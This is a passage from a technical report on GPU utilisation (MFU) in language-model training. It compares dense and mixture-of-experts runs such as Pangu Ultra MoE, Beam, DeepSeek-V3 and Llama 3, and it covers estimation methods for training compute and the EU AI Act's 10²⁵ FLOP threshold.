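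Software can affect utilisation as much as the chip does. Apple measured utilisation from 29.9% to 54.7% for the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same 256 H100s, depending on the software. Counting conventions have a smaller effect, but it is still larger than many of the gaps between runs. Olmo 3 7B's figure falls by six percentage points when the calculation accounts for its sliding windows, and the *Deep Ignorance* run's figure falls by 15 when recomputation is excluded. A difference of two or three points between two developers' figures is therefore very weak evidence of which one trained more efficiently.

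### Whether utilisation has risen since 2020

Dense-model utilisation rose between 2020 and 2022 but has not clearly risen since. The early figures were 21% for GPT-3 and 30–39% for the first large models on A100s. By the end of 2022, Google had reported 46% for PaLM and NVIDIA more than 50% in tests on A100s. The GPT-3 figure is an outside estimate for an older chip, so the size of the early increase is uncertain. But utilisation did improve on the A100 alone, and much of that improvement came from avoiding full recomputation.

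Later results on A100-class GPUs are no higher after accounting for the number of chips and changes to the model. ByteDance's MegaScale reached 55.2%, close to the 54.2% that Korthikanti and colleagues reached in 2022. MegaScale used more than five times as many GPUs, which makes high utilisation harder to achieve, but parallel layers helped. On TPU v4, Apple's 52% in 2024 was higher than PaLM's 46% but within the 44–56% range that Google had already measured in short benchmarks.

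New chips have also offset gains from better software, because communication is harder to overlap with computation on a faster chip. Reported utilisation was 38–43% for the largest H100 runs of 2024 and 43.6% for Hu's short test on the newer GB200.

Throughput per chip has risen far more than utilisation. In the largest test by Narayanan and colleagues in 2021, an A100 achieved about 123 TFLOP/s after conversion to model FLOPs. In Llama 3's main configuration, an H100 achieved 400 TFLOP/s, or 3.3 times as much. Nearly all of the increase comes from the H100's peak rate, which is 3.2 times that of the A100.

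## Published figures for mixture-of-experts models and whole fleets

Published MFU figures are mostly lower for mixture-of-experts models than for dense models. They range from about 18% to 44% for the main training stage, compared with 38–55% for most large dense runs since 2022. Averages across all the training jobs on a company's chips are lower still, at about 11–20%.

### Why mixture-of-experts models score lower

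Engineers usually place a layer's experts on different chips, an arrangement called expert parallelism. In every such layer, the chips send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts, which send back the results. According to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, this exchange can take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3 if nobody optimises it.

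The amount of arithmetic per byte sent depends on the size of each expert. Suppose the model has width h and each expert has three matrices with h × e parameters. Running one token through one expert takes 6he FLOPs in the forward pass. In a 16-bit format, sending h numbers to the expert and h numbers back takes 4h bytes. The ratio is

6he ÷ 4h = 1.5e FLOPs per byte.

The ratio doesn't depend on the model's width or the number of experts used per token. For e = 2,048, a size Huawei chose for a large model in 2025, the ratio is 3,072 FLOPs per byte. The backward pass has twice the arithmetic for the same traffic, so its ratio is twice as high.

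Whether this is enough depends on the connections between chips. Each GPU that trained Reflection's Beam model has a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. It can send 900 gigabytes per second to GPUs in the same rack, but only 50 to GPUs in other racks. It could therefore perform 2,500 FLOPs in the time it takes to send one byte within the rack, and 45,000 in the time it takes to send one to another rack. With experts of Huawei's size, forward-pass traffic within a rack would take about 80% as long as the experts' arithmetic at peak speed. The same traffic between racks would take about 15 times as long as the arithmetic. Reflection kept each layer's experts within one rack to use the faster links.

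Experts also receive few tokens each. If each token uses eight of 256 experts, an average expert gets one token in 32. A chip that ran a 4,096-token sequence through all 256 experts by itself would give each one only 128 tokens on average, and would spend much of its time reading parameters from memory. Expert parallelism helps by pooling tokens from many chips. If 64 chips each process one such sequence, an average expert receives 8,192 tokens, although the pooling adds traffic between chips.

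NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time in Llama 3 405B but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3. If the multiplications ran equally fast in both models, this difference alone would reduce an MFU of 41% to at most 29%. Choosing experts and sorting tokens takes about 9% of a layer's running time, even after optimisation. A mixture-of-experts model also needs more kernels for the same number of FLOPs, and a GPU can stand idle while its host computer prepares each one. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, so chips whose experts receive fewer tokens have to wait for the rest.

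### Pangu Ultra MoE on Ascend chips

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, reports an MFU of 30.0% for a model with 718 billion parameters, of which each token uses 39 billion. The model trained on about 6,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Before the team improved the software, MFU was 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. The next table shows how much each group of changes added. Its MFU column is calculated from the relative gains given in the paper.

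| Software | Gain over the original | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 18.9% |
| Recomputing less and moving some data to the host's memory | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Also overlapping communication with computation | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Also reducing delays caused by the host computer | 49.2% | 28.2% |
| Also fusing operations | 58.7% | 30.0% |

The largest single gain came from stopping the host computers from delaying the chips, although work on mixture-of-experts training pays most attention to communication. The team reports that it hid 95% of the communication behind computation. Pipeline idle time was 10.49% of total time, exactly matching the formula for interleaved pipelines with 16 stages, two blocks per stage and 64 micro-batches. Idle pipelines and exposed communication therefore explain only a small part of the 70% of capacity unused in the final version. Slow kernels, memory-bound operations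 and the remaining recomputation probably account for much of the rest.

Uneven demand for experts was another problem. The team wrote software that predicts which experts will be busy and moves them between chips to even out the load. This raised MFU by a relative 10%.

The FLOP count behind the 30.0% MFU probably includes attention. The run processed 1.46 million tokens per second, which is about 57 TFLOP/s per chip at six FLOPs per active parameter. By that count, an MFU of 30.0% would mean a peak of about 190 TFLOP/s per chip. If the chip's peak is higher, the team must have counted attention, the extra prediction layer or both.

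Huawei later adapted the same software to a smaller model. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% relative increase in MFU, but comparing the model's MFU with that of other runs requires the starting value. The smaller model needed less memory, so the team could train it without the recomputation that the larger model required. They could also spread its experts over two groups of chips instead of four, which reduced traffic.

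### Beam on B300 chips

Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 NVIDIA B300 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives four MFU figures and the effective training time, which Reflection calls goodput.

| Stage | MFU | How Reflection measured MFU | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 21% | Steady operation | |
| Pre-training | 18% | Average over all executed steps | 77.0% |
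| 32,000-token context | 13.7% | Median | 81.3% |
| 512,000-token context | 7.7% | Median | 86.1% |

All four figures use the dense BF16 peak and leave attention out of the FLOP count. In pre-training, leaving out attention makes little difference and the chips did not recompute activations, so MFU and HFU were nearly equal. The two long-context figures may understate the chips' useful work by more, because attention accounts for a larger share of the FLOPs when documents are long.

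The drop from 21% to 18% came from restarts. Pre-training recovered from failures 103 times in 21.9 days, and MFU rose only gradually after each restart. It typically took 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal level and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases the run crashed again before MFU had fully recovered. Reflection counts these slow periods as effective training time if the steps contributed to the final model, so they lower MFU instead.

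Multiplying 18% by 77.0% gives a utilisation of about 14% over the whole 21.9 days. As a rough check, training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 12.8% of what the chips could have done in that time at their peak rate. One possible reason for the difference is that Reflection gave every step the same weight when averaging MFU, which would make the average too high because slow steps take up more time than fast ones.

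The 77.0% also includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. For the last fifth of the steps, the team relaunched the run with several fixes, including better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule. Effective training time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%.

Some of Beam's lost speed came from a normalisation kernel that occupied so many of the GPU's processing blocks that communication had to wait. Replacing it shortened each training step by 10%; without that change, steady MFU would have been about 19%. Reflection also gave up some speed for numerical accuracy by keeping the data passed from layer to layer in FP32, which takes twice as many bytes as BF16.

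Faster training was possible on the same generation of chips. An MFU of 21% is about 473 TFLOP/s per GPU, while NVIDIA reports 1,233 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 systems, which contain B300 GPUs. But NVIDIA was benchmarking its own software, which can use faster number formats than BF16. DeepSeek-V3 also has 37 billion active parameters, 58% more than Beam, so the chips do more arithmetic for each token.

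### The figures compared

The table lists the main mixture-of-experts results. The percentages for NVIDIA's benchmarks are the published FLOP/s divided by the GB200's dense peak, which is 2,500 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 5,000 in FP8.

| Published | Model | Parameters, total and active | Chips | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 and 37 billion | 2,048 NVIDIA GPUs | MFU 38.9% or 43.7% | BF16 peak, with half or all of attention |
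| 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 and 39 billion | About 6,000 Ascend chips | MFU 30.0% | Probably includes attention |
| 2026 | NVIDIA internal model | 16 billion in total | 288 H100s | MFU 18.45% | BF16 peak, corrected FLOP count |
| 2026 | NVIDIA internal hybrid model | About 8 billion in total | 1,536 H100s | MFU 17.8–18.0% | BF16 peak, corrected FLOP count |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | 671 and 37 billion | GB200s | 1,048 TFLOP/s per GPU | 42% of BF16 peak, 21% of FP8 peak |
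| 2026 | Qwen3 benchmark | 235 billion in total | GB200s | 919 TFLOP/s per GPU | 37% of BF16 peak, 18% of FP8 peak |
| 2026 | Beam | 501 and 23 billion | 6,144 B300s | MFU 21% steady, 18% over executed steps | BF16 peak, without attention |

DeepSeek-V3's training run appears twice as efficient as Beam's partly because the two figures follow different counting rules. DeepSeek-V3 would score about 35% under Beam's rule, which leaves out attention. DeepSeek also calculated utilisation against the BF16 peak although the run was largely in FP8, which raises its figure relative to Beam's.

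The two small NVIDIA models have the lowest figures, at about 18%. Their size may be part of the reason, since a model with few parameters has small experts. Both models were also internal research jobs, and their developers may have tuned them less than a company would tune its main model.

### Why a lower MFU can be the better choice

A developer with a fixed number of chips wants the best model that those chips can train in the time available. Let C be the number of model FLOPs needed to reach a certain quality, and P the peak rate of each chip in FLOP/s. Then

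chip-hours = C ÷ (3,600 × MFU × P).

A design that halves MFU still saves chip-hours if it reduces C by more than half. Mixture-of-experts models can achieve this because they do less arithmetic per token than dense models of similar quality. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* cites recent models that cut training costs by an order of magnitude compared with dense models of equal quality.

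The next example assumes a smaller advantage. A dense model with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens at 42% MFU. A mixture-of-experts model reaches the same quality with 20 billion active parameters, but at 21% MFU. Each chip has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s. The last column shows a less favourable case, in which the mixture-of-experts model needs twice as many tokens.

| | Dense | Mixture of experts | Mixture of experts, twice the tokens |
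|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 100 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Model FLOPs | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| MFU | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| Chip-hours | 3.97 million | 1.59 million | 3.17 million |

With equal numbers of tokens, the mixture-of-experts model needs 60% fewer chip-hours at half the MFU, and it would still need fewer at any MFU above 8.4%. If it needed two and a half times as many tokens at half the MFU, it would use as many chip-hours as the other model. The comparison therefore depends on how much training each design needs to reach the same quality, which developers can learn only by training and testing models.

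Huawei faced the same trade-off in several smaller decisions, including whether to limit how many tokens each expert accepts. Tokens over the limit are dropped, meaning they skip the expert. This speeds up training because popular experts no longer delay the others. The Pangu Team tried it on a 20-billion-parameter model with the limit at 1.5 times an even share. Training loss was about 0.008 higher with 64 experts and 0.017 higher with 256. The full-size model would also have dropped about 8% of tokens, compared with 6% in the test model. The team chose to process every token, although this was slower.

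Dropping tokens can also inflate MFU. The usual formula multiplies all tokens by the active parameters, so unless the team adjusts it, it counts expert operations that the chips skipped.

The Pangu Team found a similar conflict when it penalised the router for sending too many tokens to the same experts. A strong penalty spread the work more evenly, which helps utilisation, but raised the training loss. With the same number of active parameters, 256 small experts gave a clearly lower loss than 64 or 128 larger ones, even though small experts suit the chips less well. Going to 512 brought little further benefit, so the team stopped at 256.

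Low utilisation can still be a sign of waste, and MFU is the right measure for finding it once the model is fixed. C and P are then constant, so chip-hours are inversely proportional to MFU. Huawei raised MFU from 18.9% to 30.0% without changing the model, which cut chip-hours per token by 37%. If Reflection had raised Beam's MFU from 21% to 25%, it would have used 16% fewer chip-hours. A developer who dismisses a low MFU because mixture-of-experts models are efficient may miss savings of this size.

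MFU is less reliable for choosing between designs, even similar ones. The Pangu Team simulated about 10,000 model shapes to find one that suited Ascend chips. Among the best candidates, a 61-layer model had nearly 15% higher training throughput than an otherwise identical 66-layer model. But the shallower model also needs about 8% less computation per token, which accounts for roughly half of the gain. The simulation could not show whether the five extra layers would have made the model better.

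### Averages across NVIDIA's clusters

Companies rarely publish utilisation for all their training jobs together, but NVIDIA has done so twice. Pedersen and colleagues describe a review of several large internal clusters, where training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks. They consider 35–50% healthy.

This average covers only the workloads for which an MFU was reported, about 20% of the total. Teams that log MFU probably pay more attention to efficiency than teams that don't, so the average across all workloads may have been lower. Some of the figures reported on these clusters were also wrong because they relied on faulty FLOP counts.

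In December 2026, NVIDIA published measurements from hardware counters, which do not rely on teams' own reports. Across 54.8 million GPU-hours of measurements, general language-model training averaged 17.2%, while the best-tuned runs reached 30–40%. These numbers come from a summary that an NVIDIA AI model wrote for the company's post, so they warrant a little more caution than those in the paper.

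The counters include recomputation and padding, so the corresponding MFU must be lower than 17.2%. If every job had used full recomputation with 3% padding, average MFU would have been about 12.5%. With the same padding and no recomputation, it would have been 16.7%. The reported average of 20% is higher than either, which would make sense if the jobs with a reported MFU were more efficient than the rest. But the two averages may cover different clusters and periods.

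A fleet average also depends on how much weight each job gets. The 608 H100 jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied had a mean MFU of 25.1% when every job counted equally. Weighting each job by its number of GPUs lowers the mean to 23.3%, mainly because some of the largest jobs were among the least efficient. Weighting by GPU-hours would be better still, because it also accounts for how long each job ran.

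### xAI's 11%

The best-known fleet figure comes from a leaked internal memo at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quoted the memo in April. In it, Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had taken over as xAI's president, called the training performance of xAI's computing systems "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months.

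The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in the preceding weeks, a figure that Business Insider's article did not give. The Information's source was a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. xAI had about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs at the time. A researcher at a rival company called 11% "appallingly low", but also said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%.

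Neither article explains how xAI counted FLOPs, or which GPUs and how much of their time it included in the denominator. The 11% could cover one large run, all training jobs or every GPU the company owned. It may or may not include idle time, failed runs and chips that were generating text for reinforcement learning.

The peak rate is just as uncertain. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 GB200s. If the H200 has the same peak as the H100, the GB200s were 13% of these chips but provided 27% of their total BF16 peak, so using the H100's peak for every chip would overstate MFU by about a fifth. If xAI trained in BF16 but divided by the FP8 peak, the 11% figure would understate MFU by half, and the true value would be 22%, about the same as Beam's.

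Some coverage treated the percentage as a count of working GPUs. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, wrote that xAI was using the equivalent of about 60,000 GPUs. That is a fair conversion in terms of arithmetic at peak speed, but it does not mean that the other 490,000 were switched off or available for other work. That reading would also imply, wrongly, that Meta left more than half its GPUs unused while training Llama 3.

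An invented fleet shows how an average of 11% can arise when most chips are busy.

| Use | Share of chips | MFU | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 40% | 20% | 8 points |
| Small experiments | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
| Generating text for reinforcement learning | 20% | Not counted | 0 |
| Idle or under repair | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Whole fleet | 100% | | 11% |

In this fleet, 90% of the chips are working and the main run is about as efficient as Beam's. The company could raise its average by tuning the experiments, but researchers often run an experiment only once, and the engineering time might cost more than the chip time it saved. The Information also describes training as "bursty", because researchers use many GPUs at once and then fewer while they study the results. These slower periods lower a fleet average that includes idle chips, but don't change the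 MFU of each run.

Mujtaba compared xAI's 11% with 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, describing the last two as fleet-wide figures. They match the published MFU of two individual training runs, Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs and PaLM on 6,144 TPUs. Both were dense models that large teams had tuned carefully, and neither figure includes experiments, idle chips or time lost between steps. PaLM also dates from 2022 and ran on much older chips.

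Even a single run's MFU is lower when the calculation includes spare chips. Reflection trained Beam on racks of 72 GPUs, using 64 in each rack for the run and keeping eight as spares that could do lower-priority work. Dividing Beam's steady throughput by the peak throughput of all 72 would lower its MFU from 21% to 18.7%.

If xAI's 11% does describe a fleet, NVIDIA's averages of 17–20% are a better comparison than Meta's figure. xAI's utilisation would then be a little over half of NVIDIA's, instead of a quarter of Meta's. That would still be poor, and Nicolls's memo suggests that xAI's own management thought so. But the 50% target Mujtaba mentions would be hard to reach, because it is well above the 30–40% that NVIDIA gives for its best-tuned runs. No full training run in the table of mixture-of-experts models reached 50%, even in steady operation.

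SpaceX has since started renting out the chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that this now brings in more than half of the company's revenue, and that Musk has warned engineers they could be fired for "wasting GPUs". Average utilisation across the whole fleet would now depend partly on how well other companies' software runs on it.

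## Estimating a run's training compute from chips and time

To estimate a model's training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, analysts also need a utilisation figure, which is usually the least certain input. If n chips with a peak rate of P each work for t seconds at an average utilisation of U, training compute is

C = n × t × P × U.

The product n × t × P is the number of operations the chips could have performed at their peak rate, and U is the share they achieved. Developers often publish n × t as a single figure, in chip-hours or chip-days.

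Epoch AI demonstrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. In a 16-bit format, a V100 has a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, so at 30% utilisation

C = 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 TFLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

Only the chip time came from OpenAI. Epoch AI inferred the number format from the date and the size of the company, and assumed 30% utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

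Some explanations leave out utilisation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) multiply an A100's peak rate by the number of seconds in a week and get 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. They call this a simplified explanation. At 40% utilisation, the chip would perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in a week.

### Counting operations instead

The alternative is to count operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. For a dense language model, this usually means six FLOPs per parameter per training token.

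Epoch AI's example is the original transformer from 2017. A forward pass took about 310 million FLOPs per token, and including the backward pass triples this. The model trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, for a total of about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. This calculation does not require knowing which chips were used or how efficiently they ran.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations where it can, because this avoids assuming a utilisation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that regulators prefer the hardware method because it is simple, works for any training technique and does not require developers to reveal a model's design or dataset size. A cloud company could also confirm roughly how many chips a customer used and for how long.

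The two recommendations suit different users. Epoch AI usually works from public information and has to guess the utilisation, while a regulator can ask the developer for the measured value. However, the hardware method gives regulators only one total for everything the chips did. If a law counts only some activities, the developer has to separate them by another method.

Erben and colleagues compared 23 models with enough published detail for both methods and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. They suggest calculating both and taking the harmonic mean, which is always closer to the lower estimate. For estimates of 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10²⁴ and the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so this model would exceed a legal threshold of 10²⁵ only if the ordinary average were used.

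When neither method is possible, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then finds the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. This works best for models with similar algorithmic efficiency, since a better training method can raise scores without using more compute.

### Default values and their uncertainty

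Epoch AI's default utilisation range of 30–50% is narrow compared with the other uncertainties in many estimates. If an analyst assumes 40%, the compute estimate is 33% too high when the true utilisation is 30%, and 20% too low when it is 50%. Epoch AI grades each estimate by the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability.

| Grade | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
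| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | Only utilisation is unknown |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | The number format is also unknown |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | Chips and training time come from secondhand reports |

MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the Tensor Cores. Epoch AI estimates that these details could change the calculated compute by a factor of four. GPT-4's entry is speculative because Epoch AI had only secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

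The default utilisation range fits most large dense runs but can be badly wrong for mixture-of-experts models. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 B300s over 21.9 days. At their peak BF16 rate, those chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in that time, so an analyst who assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 1.05 × 10²⁵. Calculating compute from Beam's active parameters and training tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. The hardware estimate is 3.1 times too high, just outside the range for a "confident" estimate.

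Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60% for language models. A lower range appears in work that Epoch AI published in March 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had spent on training the models they released. They started from each model's training compute and rearranged the formula to get a cost:

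cost = C ÷ (3,600 × P × U) × price per chip-hour.

Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training, lower than Epoch AI's usual default, because they assumed the chips were H800s. An H800 has the same peak rate as an H100 but slower memory and slower connections to other chips, so it spends more time waiting for data.

Assuming low utilisation reduces an estimate of training compute based on chip-hours but raises an estimate of cost based on training compute. For a fixed number of FLOPs and a fixed price per chip-hour, a run at 15% utilisation costs 2.3 times as much as one at 35%.

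To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values of utilisation and price. They set 10% of the utilisation values below 15% and 10% above 35%, which puts the median at about 23%. Each simulation applied a single pre-training utilisation to all the models, so a value that was too low for one model was likely to be too low for the others, and the errors did not cancel out.

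They estimated that released models accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development spending on compute, and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The released models' share of FLOPs is probably higher, because experiments usually have lower utilisation than final training runs and so produce fewer FLOPs per dollar. If Z.ai's other work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 22% of the FLOPs.

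Two of Denain and Wu's inputs are uncertain. Their main text gives a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, but their appendix gives 1–10%. Using the middle of the lower range instead of the middle of the higher one roughly triples the estimated cost of that stage. They also use an FP8 peak of 1,513 TFLOP/s for the H800, although twice its BF16 peak would be 1,978. The lower number may belong to another version of the chip. If so, the estimated cost of MiniMax-M2, the only model in their sample affected, would be about 31% too high.

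### Recovering Llama 3 405B's utilisation

If training compute and chip-hours are both public, the formula also gives the average utilisation:

U = C ÷ (n × t × P).

For Llama 3 405B, Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and 30.84 million H100-hours in the model card. At the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in that time, so average utilisation was 34.6%. This is below the 38–43% MFU Meta published for its three training configurations.

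Part of the gap comes from the FLOP count. Meta's total matches six FLOPs per parameter per token, for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. In a benchmarking guide for the same model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 9% more per token. Attention would add about that much if the count included every pair of tokens.

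Erben and colleagues also made a more detailed estimate that accounts for the long sequences near the end of training. Their total of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP is close to the result of counting half the token pairs and assuming that all 800 billion long-context tokens were in full-length sequences. The table shows how the average utilisation changes with the count.

| What the count includes | Training compute (FLOPs) | Average utilisation |
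|---|---|---|
| Six FLOPs per parameter per token | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 34.6% |
| Erben and colleagues' detailed count | 4.06 × 10²⁵ | 37.0% |
| NVIDIA's count, applied to all tokens | 4.13 × 10²⁵ | 37.6% |
| All token pairs, with 800 billion tokens in full-length sequences | 4.35 × 10²⁵ | 39.6% |

The last row is an upper limit, because many of the 800 billion tokens were in shorter sequences.

Lost time probably explains most of the remaining gap. An MFU of 41% multiplied by 90% effective training time is about 37%, the same as the detailed count gives. The close match is partly luck, because Meta's rule for counting attention is unknown, its MFU figures leave out the early part of the run, and the published hours may include work after pre-training.

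The rule of six alone would suggest a larger loss. Dividing 34.6% by 41% gives 84%, which an analyst might mistake for the effective training time. This conflicts with Meta's own figure only because the 34.6% and 41% figures count attention differently.

A forward estimate for Llama 3 would have been reasonably accurate. With Epoch AI's default utilisation range, the published GPU-hours give 3.3–5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which includes every total in the table. The published MFU of 41% would give 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 18% more than Meta's total and 11% more than the detailed count.

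### Recovering DeepSeek-V3's utilisation

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that training took 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million H800-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so the rule of six (six FLOPs per active parameter per token) gives 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

The chips could have performed 9.48 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in those hours at their BF16 peak. Average utilisation was therefore 34.6% of the BF16 peak, or 17.3% of the FP8 peak. The match with Llama 3's 34.6% is a coincidence and does not mean that DeepSeek and Meta lost the same amount of time.

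DeepSeek's published MFU is 38.9% when half of the token pairs in attention are counted and 43.7% when all of them are. The treatment of attention explains the whole gap. A rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens is 1,543 tokens per second on each GPU, which is the speed DeepSeek reports for normal operation. The GPU-hours therefore include no time for restarts, so either the run lost almost no time or DeepSeek calculated the hours from its normal speed.

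The length of the run is only a weak check on the calculated total. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, says training took 55 days on 2,048 GPUs. That would be 2.70 million GPU-hours, 1.5% more than the calculated total. But the 55 days could be a rounded conversion of the GPU-hours, in which case it adds no evidence.

The hours and the FLOPs must also cover the same work. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), another review, V3's whole training process took 2.788 million H800-hours. That total includes stages after the main pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing only the pre-training FLOPs by the full total would lower the apparent utilisation to 33.1%.

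DeepSeek-V3's utilisation of 34.6% is almost at the upper value of Denain and Wu's range, 35%. A cost estimate that assumed 15% would have counted 6.2 million GPU-hours, 2.3 times the published number. The range could still be right for other developers, because DeepSeek put unusual effort into adapting its software to the H800, and a less carefully tuned run on the same chips could have much lower utilisation.

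### Choosing the right utilisation

The right value of U depends on what the estimate is for. Using MFU gives the operations the model required, which is what training compute normally means. Using HFU gives the operations the chips performed, which is more useful for checking hardware records or estimating electricity use. With full recomputation, using HFU in place of MFU overestimates training compute by a third, while using MFU in place of HFU underestimates the operations performed by 25%.

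The peak rate must be the one that the developer used to calculate the MFU. Multiplying DeepSeek's 43.7% by the FP8 peak, for example, would double the result. An unusual peak doesn't affect the estimate if both calculations use it, because it cancels out. A published figure for achieved FLOP/s per chip already equals P × U, so it can be used without knowing the peak.

The time must also match the MFU, since multiplying a steady-state MFU by all elapsed hours counts stoppages as training time. The next table shows the error that each of these mistakes causes on its own.

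| Mistake | Estimate ÷ correct value |
|---|---|
| Using HFU for model FLOPs, with full recomputation | 1.33 |
| Using MFU for operations performed, with full recomputation | 0.75 |
| Using the sparse peak with an MFU based on the dense peak | 2.00 |
| Using the FP8 peak with an MFU based on the BF16 peak | 2.00 |
| Using the BF16 peak with an MFU based on the FP8 peak | 0.50 |
| Applying steady-state MFU to all elapsed time, with 90% effective training time | 1.11 |
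| Applying Beam's steady 21% to all 21.9 days of pre-training | 1.64 |
| Leaving out utilisation, when the true value is 40% | 2.50 |

Errors in the same estimate multiply. An analyst who used HFU from a fully recomputed run, the sparse peak, and all elapsed hours when only 90% were effective training time would overestimate training compute by a factor of about 3 (1.33 × 2 × 1.11). That error is about as large as Epoch AI's "confident" grade allows. Errors can also cancel, so a plausible total does not prove that the inputs were right.

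Rounding matters much less than what the figure measures. If a developer publishes an MFU of 40%, rounded to the nearest whole number, the error is at most about 1% of that figure.

### How the European Union measures training compute

These choices can have legal consequences because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. In the United States, a 2023 executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

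When Heim and Koessler studied these thresholds in 2024, there was no standard way to measure training compute. They considered the exact method unimportant because the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That argument works for a regulator following the whole industry, but is little help to a developer whose model is close to a threshold.

An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models describes two acceptable ways to estimate training compute (European Commission, 2025). One counts operations from the model's design. The other uses the hardware formula, with "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" over the period of use as the last factor.

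"GPU utilisation" is a confusing term here because monitoring screens show a different, much higher percentage under the same name. The formula makes sense only if the term means a share of peak arithmetic performance. Erben and colleagues state that the factor is MFU.

The Commission's treatment of recomputation supports this reading. Developers need not count operations that the chips repeat to save memory, so an estimate based on HFU would be too high. The annex does not mention steps lost in a crash, but developers can probably exclude these too, because they don't contribute to the model's capabilities, which is the Commission's general test for counting compute.

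The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the number format, so an FP4 operation counts as much as one in BF16. Developers still need the peak rate that matches each run's utilisation figure.

An estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported value. Developers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. If the number of chips changes during training, they can apply the formula to each period and add the results.

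The Commission's examples assume high utilisation. For an unnamed language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, the annex assumes 50% utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Most published MFU figures for large H100 runs are closer to 40%, which would give 5.3 × 10²³. The difference is within the permitted error, but 50% is a poor default for a developer that has measured its own MFU.

The counting method in the annex also contains an apparent mistake. The Commission allows developers to ignore attention if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the sequence length, a condition that practically every language model meets. One twelfth of the sequence length should instead be compared with the model's width, as follows from the formulas for attention and the layers' matrices when half of the token pairs are counted. Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384, and one twelfth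 of its longest sequence length is 10,923. At that length, attention adds about two thirds to the compute given by the rule of six.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Official technical standards could eventually settle some of the open questions about measurement, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

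### A run close to the threshold

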